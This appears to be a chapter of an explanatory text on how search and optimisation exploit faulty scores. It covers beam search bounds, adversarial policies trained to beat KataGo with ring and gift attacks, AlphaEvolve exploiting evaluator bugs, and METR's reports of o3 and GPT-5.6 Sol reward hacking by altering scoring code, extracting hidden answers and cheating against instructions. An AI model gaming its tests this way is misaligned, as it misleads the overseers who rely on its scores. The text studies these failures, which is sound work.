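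### A guarantee for beam search

In theory, beam search can need far fewer samples than best-of-N. If an answer has 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds about once in a million. Beam search samples one step at a time, and a handful of samples per step will usually include the right continuation.

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a search that scores partial answers by how likely the language model is to write them and uses a reward model only on complete answers. The number of samples needed to keep the right answer in the beam grows only polynomially with the answer's length, whereas the known guarantees for best-of-N can require exponentially many. The method also drops continuations that appear too rarely among the samples, because a rare continuation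 that turns up by chance can otherwise crowd out the right one.

The proof needs the strong condition that, at every length, the beginning of the right answer is more likely than any other beginning by a clear margin. The right next token is then always the most likely one, so a program that could read the model's probabilities would find the answer without search by taking the most likely token each time. The theorem covers the case where the program can only sample from the model. He and colleagues show that when the condition fails, beam search can discard the right answer no matter how many samples it draws.

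The bound also has a term for the reward model's final choice, and this term still grows exponentially with length. In the 20-step example, the term is about 2,000 times the reward model's typical error, so the bound is useful only if that error is below about 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee therefore covers whether the right answer reaches the final beam, but does little to ensure that an imperfect reward model will then choose it.

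### When step-by-step search helps

Search has the clearest advantage when complete attempts rarely succeed and there is time for only a few. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. Eight complete attempts have a 0.8% chance of including a correct one. With the same amount of text, the model can write eight candidates for each step and keep the one a scorer rates highest. Even if the scorer picks a correct candidate only 80% of the time, the search succeeds with probability $0.8^{10}$, or 11%.

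Running the search ten times would raise this to 68% if the scorer's mistakes were independent between runs. If the scorer makes the same mistakes every time, the extra runs add nothing, while each additional complete attempt still raises the chance of success. That would explain why search did better in Yu and colleagues' experiments with one answer and worse with 32.

Whether the lost coverage matters depends on how the user picks an answer. A program that checks formal proofs can find the one correct proof among thousands of failures, so coverage is the same as success. Without such a check, the method used to choose an answer can miss a correct one. In Cinquin and colleagues' experiment, at least one of eight answers was correct 79.8% of the time, but the process reward model's choice was correct only 72.7% of the time. The deficits that Yu and colleagues measured are in coverage. Final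 accuracy may differ much less, because a scorer that can't recognise a good first step may also fail to pick the right answer from 32 complete ones.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, that tree search works best where the program can reliably check final answers, as in much of mathematics and programming. The typical gains they cite, 10% to 40%, are over greedy decoding, which writes a single answer and uses far less computation. A fair test would compare tree search with best-of-N using the same amount of computation and the same checker.

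## Attacks on strong Go programs

In the experiments on language models, nobody was trying to make the scorer fail. A game program may face an opponent who is trying to make it fail, and its average strength doesn't limit how badly that opponent can make it play. Suppose a Go program misjudges a kind of position that comes up in one ordinary game in 10,000, and loses every game in which it comes up. Those losses make up 0.01% of its ordinary games, too few to notice in a match. But an opponent who can bring about such a position in 80% of games will win at least 80% of them.

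A program's exploitability is the most an opponent could win against it, minus the most an opponent could win against a perfect player. Nobody can calculate this for Go, but researchers can train an opponent against a particular program and measure how often it wins, which gives a lower bound. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes such a test for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against opponents trained to beat them, though this result rests on one training run per program.

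### Training an attacker

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's search, network and self-play training closely follow AlphaZero's.

The researchers did not use the network's weights, but they could run the network on any position they liked, and the version they attacked never changed. Their attacker was a second, much smaller network, which they trained as follows:

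1. The attacker plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns, so that it doesn't learn to imitate KataGo.
2. When it searches ahead, it uses its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies.
3. It starts against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a stronger version or one that searches more.

The result is an adversarial policy, one trained to make a particular opponent play badly. Wang and colleagues produced two, which win in quite different ways.

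### The first attack depended on scoring rules

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. The opponent captures the group by filling all its liberties. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead, or unable to avoid capture, and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these experiments mostly skip that step, so a few dead stones can stop a large area from counting for either player. The first attacker took one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. When KataGo passed, the attacker also passed, and its corner was enough to win.

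This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, KataGo always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%.

KataGo lost these games under the computer rules it had trained on, and Wang and colleagues had switched off the features that make it follow human customs. A Go player might still object that KataGo had won by any human standard, and the attack has little bearing on Go as people play it. The attack also failed once KataGo searched even 32 simulated lines of play per move. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, the attacker lost every game.

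### The second attack captured a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program. It won by capturing stones, which counts under any scoring rules, and it also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

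They estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human player when it runs more than about 128 simulations per move. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The win rates in the last two rows are imprecise, since 36 wins in 50 games are compatible with a true win rate from about 58% to 84%.

In one example of the attack, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. On move 20, the attacker began to build a small square of stones that any good player would consider dead. KataGo surrounded them with a connected ring of stones, which the attacker slowly enclosed from outside, starting on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring and the game.

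In most of the games it lost, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it. To check that the ring caused this error, the researchers broke it by changing one or two stones, without changing the best moves or the winner. Many versions of KataGo then gave a completely different evaluation.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring-shaped group, the information comes back to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as very safe, however few it has.

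The attacker ranked as a novice on a public Go server, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. It beats KataGo only by steering the game into positions that KataGo evaluates incorrectly, which makes this a clear case of adversarial Goodhart.

### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the same attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs stronger than any human. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the attacker was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than those of its actual opponents.

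People could use the strategy more flexibly. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server without a computer's help. He also won after giving it nine free moves at the start, enough of an advantage that a human professional would expect to beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 simulations each. Other players have since beaten several programs in the same way. Friedel used the same kind of trick to draw against a 1983 chess computer, but he had found the weakness himself.

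Pelrine's wins show that a player can carry out the attack without access to the victim's network. But finding the attack took extensive access, about a million training games, and 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Many players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

Rings like these are very rare in ordinary play, so the win rates measure how reliably an attacker can produce them, not how often KataGo blunders in a normal game. People who use KataGo to review ordinary games will seldom encounter the problem.

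### Why more search didn't fix it

KataGo's search scores positions with the same network that misjudges the ring. As with a fortress in chess, scoring more positions doesn't help if the network makes the same mistake in all of them. Unlike a fortress, however, the ring has a decisive event ahead, the capture, and a search that follows the right line far enough will find it.

Very few simulations may reach the capture. Suppose that at each move leading to it, the search gives the right move a fifth of its simulations. If the capture takes three moves, one simulation in 125 reaches it, or about 13 out of 1,600. If it takes eight, only one in 390,625 does, or two or three in a million. The search then averages those few results with a huge number of scores that rate KataGo as winning.

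Wang and colleagues tested the effect of search on ten positions from lost games. In each, an expert had identified KataGo's last chance to win.

| Simulations | Positions where KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

This is a real improvement, but the positions came from an early attacker that had trained against KataGo using at most 256 simulations. The final attacker trained against up to 131,072 and learned to set deeper traps. In the games it won against KataGo using 10 million simulations, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 in the earlier attacker's games. Even with a billion simulations, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions tested from games the final attacker had won against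 a million.

The falling win rates also overstate how much search protects KataGo, because the attacker made mistakes. It modeled KataGo as replying without search, and sometimes delayed a capture because it didn't predict KataGo's defense. In one set of 50 games against KataGo using a million simulations, the attacker lost nine, five of them from winning positions. When it accounted for KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five. Winning those five games would have raised its win rate from 82% to 92%.

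Training on game results did not correct the score either, because self-play seldom produces a ring. When it does, both sides misjudge the ring, so neither is likely to attack it. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a similar gap in chess. A network scored one position as level although it was clearly lost. Ordinary search avoided the position, so self-play produced no results that could correct the score. The paper proposes a search that deliberately visits such positions during training. The method is meant to produce stronger play with less computation, and it may or may not stop a trained attacker.

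### Three defences

Wu first responded by starting a small share of KataGo's training games, initially 0.08%, from positions with rings. Within months, the original attacker won none of 400 games against the new version at 1,600 simulations. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against this version, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They judged each by whether a newly trained attacker could beat it. The last column compares the victim's training with the attacker's total, which includes the training of any earlier attacker it started from.

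| Defence | Attack | Simulations | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
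| | Ring, final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Different kind of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, apparently to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives the forbidden moves as part of its input. More search weakens this attack faster than it weakens the ring attacks. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack is also hard for people to learn.

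For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the program against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved program. After nine rounds, the program could beat all the attackers it had trained against. But the final attacker, trained after the last round of defence, found another kind of ring. A human player would see only a slight difference between this ring and the earlier kind, and could defend against it just as easily.

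A separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions also won most games at 512 simulations, but only 4% at 4,096, so this defence did make some attacks harder. It also appears to have weakened the program in ordinary play, since the defended program lost 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo it had started from, with equal search.

The third defence tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas. Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play. The new program played at a professional level but was also vulnerable to ring attacks. Even the original attacker, which had not trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 simulations.

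This counts against explanations that rely on convolution alone and leaves self-play training as a likely cause, though a much larger transformer might do better. However, the attack on this program took a lot of computation. The extra training alone used about 73% as much as the victim's entire training.

Some of these failures would matter less if they were ordinary mistakes by a program that hasn't solved Go, so Tseng and colleagues asked whether a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the critical moment, would reliably do better. None of the defended programs passed this test. Against a ring attack, for example, an amateur can capture the stones inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring itself.

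The most hopeful finding is that training a Go program against any fixed attack is quick and effective. Training against enough different attacks might therefore make the program robust, but someone has to find those attacks first. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

### Results since then

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers reduced an attacker's success rate from 70% to 24% and played better Go. Tseng and colleagues say the test used ring positions from the original attack. They had found that defences usually work against an attack that can't adapt, so this result doesn't show how the network would fare against a new attack.

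Programs trained like AlphaZero also make serious mistakes without an attacker trained to beat them. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) examines Connect Four and Chomp, a game in which players take turns eating pieces of a chocolate bar and try to avoid a poisoned square. The program plays both games strongly, but sometimes throws away a winning position long before the end. Researchers can detect these errors because they know the correct results.

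Researchers don't have the true values of positions in full-sized Go to check a program's evaluations against, so they depend on attackers to find the errors. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a superhuman Go program that withstands newly trained attackers.

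## Observations of systems scored by automatic tests

A search can exploit a faulty score even when no opponent is steering it towards the fault. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported this in systems they were using for mathematics or testing on programming work. Most of the researchers had not set out to attack the scorer, and noticed a problem because a score was impossible or suspiciously high.

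### Impossible scores in mathematics

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, looks for mathematical objects by evolving computer programs. A language model rewrites a program, an evaluator runs and scores the new version, and the best-scoring programs become starting points for further rewrites. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). In their usual setup, each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to search for a good object, and its score is that of the best object it finds. A single rewrite can therefore lead to millions of scored candidates, so even a rare error in the evaluator has many chances to occur.

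AlphaEvolve improved on the best known results for several problems, but the researchers also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which it found faults in the evaluator instead of real solutions. This happened on the first problem they tried, which asks for a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, and AlphaEvolve always produced a highly irregular function with an impossibly high score, since mathematicians had already proved that the true value can't exceed 0.411.

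An irregular function can make such an evaluator return the wrong value. For example, an evaluator might estimate a function's average by checking ten points. A function that equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else has an average of 0, but the evaluator returns 1. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, whose integrals a program can calculate exactly. They didn't rerun this problem, but the restriction worked on several related ones.

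In another problem, they did repair the evaluator and try again. The problem asks how few triangles a large network can have if a given share of its pairs of nodes are connected. Alexander Razborov had already found the exact minimum for every share. AlphaEvolve had to produce 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph of triangles against connections. The evaluator joined these points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and smaller areas scored better. The area soon fell below that under Razborov's curve, which no set of real networks can achieve.

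The error came from using straight lines. The curve bulges upward between certain points, so a line joining two points on it can pass below it. If half of all pairs are connected, a network need not contain any triangles. If two thirds are connected, at least 22.2% of all triples must form triangles. Halfway between these two points, the line gives 11.1%, but the true minimum is 11.9%. AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

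The true minimum never falls as the share of connections rises, and it rises at most three times as fast as that share. Each network therefore sets an upper limit on the minimum at every other share, and the repaired evaluator takes the lowest of these limits. With only the two networks in the example, the limit halfway between them is 22.2%. This is much less accurate than the straight line's 11.1%, but it is never below the true minimum, so no choice of networks can score better than the true curve. With the new score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct solution.

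The researchers had asked AlphaEvolve for 100 lists of numbers without telling it what the problem was. It therefore had no information to distinguish an invalid answer from a clever one, so "cheating" here describes the result rather than a motive.

In both problems, AlphaEvolve judged solutions only by the evaluator's score and used the same score to choose which programs the language model rewrote next. The score was a bad measure of the final solutions and a bad estimate of which programs were worth developing further.

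### Guarding the evaluator

For other problems, Georgiev and colleagues expected trouble and built in safeguards:

| Task | Possible false solution | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Find a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others | Corners almost on top of each other | Divide the error by the square of the shortest side |
| Make seven or eight equal cylinders all touch each other | Nearly parallel cylinders that exploit rounding errors | Count contacts only inside a fixed cube |
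| Find a function that stops changing sign as early as possible | A function that exploits rounding errors | Check with slower, exact fractions |
| Find a polynomial whose size varies little around a circle | Peaks between the sampled points | Recheck finished results at more points |

An inexact score can also be harmless if something more reliable checks the result. Researchers used AlphaEvolve to look for the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It searched for arrangements by minimising the total overlap, which rounding errors usually kept from reaching exactly zero. Once the overlap was small enough, the researchers could prove that an arrangement with no overlap existed nearby. In 11 dimensions, this raised the record from 592 spheres to 593.

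Other scores were correct for every case the evaluator tried but misleading about cases it did not try. One problem asks how small the set of sums and the set of products of $N$ numbers can both be, modulo a prime. The best known construction gives a size of about $N^{3/2}$. For primes around a billion, where $N$ is about 31,600, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better. The researchers concluded that the improvement was an artefact of the small size and would disappear for larger primes.

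The researchers compare AlphaEvolve's sets to an older construction for ordinary whole numbers, in which the size grows like $N^{2-c/\log\log N}$. The fraction $c/\log\log N$ shrinks extremely slowly. With $c=1.17$, the exponent is 1.5 at $N=31{,}600$ and only about 1.8 at $N=10^{100}$. Testing somewhat larger primes would hardly have changed the result, so the researchers needed a mathematical argument to see that the improvement wouldn't last.

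A tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad had a similar gap between the prompt and the evaluator. The task is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an $n\times n$ grid, leaving exactly one uncovered square in each row and column. The prompt asked for a program that works for every $n$, but the evaluator tried only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares, but the one that the researchers tested on other sizes performed inconsistently. The score was still good enough for the original Olympiad question, which used a 2025 × 2025 grid, because 2025 is 45².

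In the last two problems, the score was a bad estimate of performance on untested sizes. An evaluation function has a similar problem when it assesses the position at the depth limit correctly but is a poor guide to how the game will continue.

A surprising score is sometimes correct. In a problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve kept falling slightly short of what the researchers believed was possible. When they looked at its polynomials, they realised they had overlooked the effect of one of the problem's conditions. They corrected their conjecture, and another mathematician has since proved the new inequalities.

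### Language models that exploit their tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives language models programming and research tasks and scores many of the results with code. The score is meant to show whether a model has solved the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 and several other models sometimes got high scores by altering the scoring code or finding an answer stored for checking, which researchers call reward hacking.

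METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, which implies a rate of at least 30%. The model could see the whole scoring function on the second set, but those tasks may also have been harder and the software around the model may have differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the higher rate.

METR's staff had another model flag suspicious runs in the first set, where many tasks were scored only as pass or fail, and then reviewed those runs by hand. In the second set, they started with runs whose scores were unusually high. They also compared the two methods on runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together the methods found five cases, but only two of the five were found by both. METR therefore thinks its counts may be far too low.

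The agent that drove in circles in CoastRunners had no information that its designers wanted it to finish the race, but o3 seems to have been able to identify what its users wanted. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans matched the user's intention, it answered no 10 times out of 10. On one task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt described the work as helping scientists with real research.

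These tests were a poor final score because a run could pass them without solving the task. METR notes that the models received no reward for their scores in its evaluations. It infers that they learned the behaviour earlier, when training rewarded them for high scores on similar tasks. This inference is plausible, but METR did not observe the training.

Penalising a model when a monitor flags reward hacking during training makes the monitor's judgement part of the score. METR warns that the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find faults and then repairing the scoring code, much as the mathematicians did with the triangle problem.

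### GPT-5.6 Sol and the time horizon

A year later, reward hacking made one of METR's main measurements, the 50% time horizon, almost meaningless. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. A horizon of ten hours therefore doesn't mean that the model works for ten hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

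The result depends on what happens to the runs in which the model cheated. In this invented example, a model attempts ten tasks of each length:

| Human time | Solved | Cheated | Failed | Success rate if cheating fails | If cheating succeeds | If cheating runs are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 | 0 | 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 5 | 3 | 2 | 50% | 80% | 71% |
| 32 hours | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10% | 70% | 25% |

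If cheating counts as failure, the horizon is 8 hours. If it counts as success, the model passes more than half of even the longest tasks, so the horizon is beyond 32 hours, but the data can't show how far. Excluding the cheating runs puts the horizon between 8 and 32 hours, but the success rate for the longest tasks is then based on four runs.

METR (2026) reports the same pattern for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

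| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range its tasks can measure, and dropping the cheating runs left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. The lowest follows METR's normal practice, but it would be too low if the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on, and too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

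METR found that one model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR says the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

The tests were again a bad final score because they accepted runs that had not solved the task. The horizon was also a bad estimate of what the model could do on other work of the same length, which is what it is meant to indicate. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says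 the review changed none of its conclusions.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Automatic tests can also be too strict. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real Python projects. A model is given a description of a problem and the existing code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. The tests are meant to measure whether the fix correctly solves the problem described.

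OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of one particular solution, in one case a function with a specific name that the description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify, and the other seven had various faults.

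If nobody could pass those 82 problems, the highest possible benchmark score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement may not have been real. Three experts had already reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to choose the 500.

A test that is too strict harms a search less than one that is too lenient. Suppose a model always writes a correct fix but uses the required function name only one time in five. A single attempt passes 20% of the time, but at least one of ten attempts passes 89% of the time, and any fix that passes is correct. With a lenient test, extra attempts also give the search more chances to find a wrong program that passes.

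A second flaw in the benchmark raised scores. Its problems and solutions are public, and all three models that OpenAI checked for memorization could reproduce parts of them. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the option from a later version of the software. So a test that rejects most correct solutions can reward a model for having seen the original one.

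The strict tests are a bad final score because they mark correct work as wrong. Memorisation is a different fault, because a remembered fix may work perfectly, but passing is then a bad estimate of how the model would do on a new problem. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

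### How common these failures are

None of these reports gives a general rate of failure, partly because each way of searching finds a particular kind of error. OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, where overly strict tests are most likely. The 59.4% figure therefore doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, and the audit couldn't show how often wrong programs pass. METR checked unusually high scores, so its search favored cases where the score was too high. Georgiev and colleagues reported on every problem they tried, including their failures, but they could have missed an evaluator error that produced a believable score.

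People are also more likely to publish a striking failure than an uneventful success, and nobody has counted how many automatic scorers work as intended. *EvilGenie* (2025), a more systematic benchmark of reward hacking, compares hidden tests, judgements by language models and checks for edited test files with human review. The language models were very good at spotting clear cases, and hidden tests added little. Reward hacking also occurred in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two widely used coding agents, so it isn't confined to METR's tasks. But the rate in ordinary programming may differ from the rate on a benchmark like this one.

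The reports also can't establish whether more capable models exploit their tests more. In the reward model experiments, researchers could increase the optimisation alone and watch a trusted score fall. But o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ in both capability and training. METR also did not report GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same tasks with the faults repaired, which would have shown how many it could solve honestly. METR did run a controlled comparison of different instructions for o3, but only on one task, with 20 runs per prompt.
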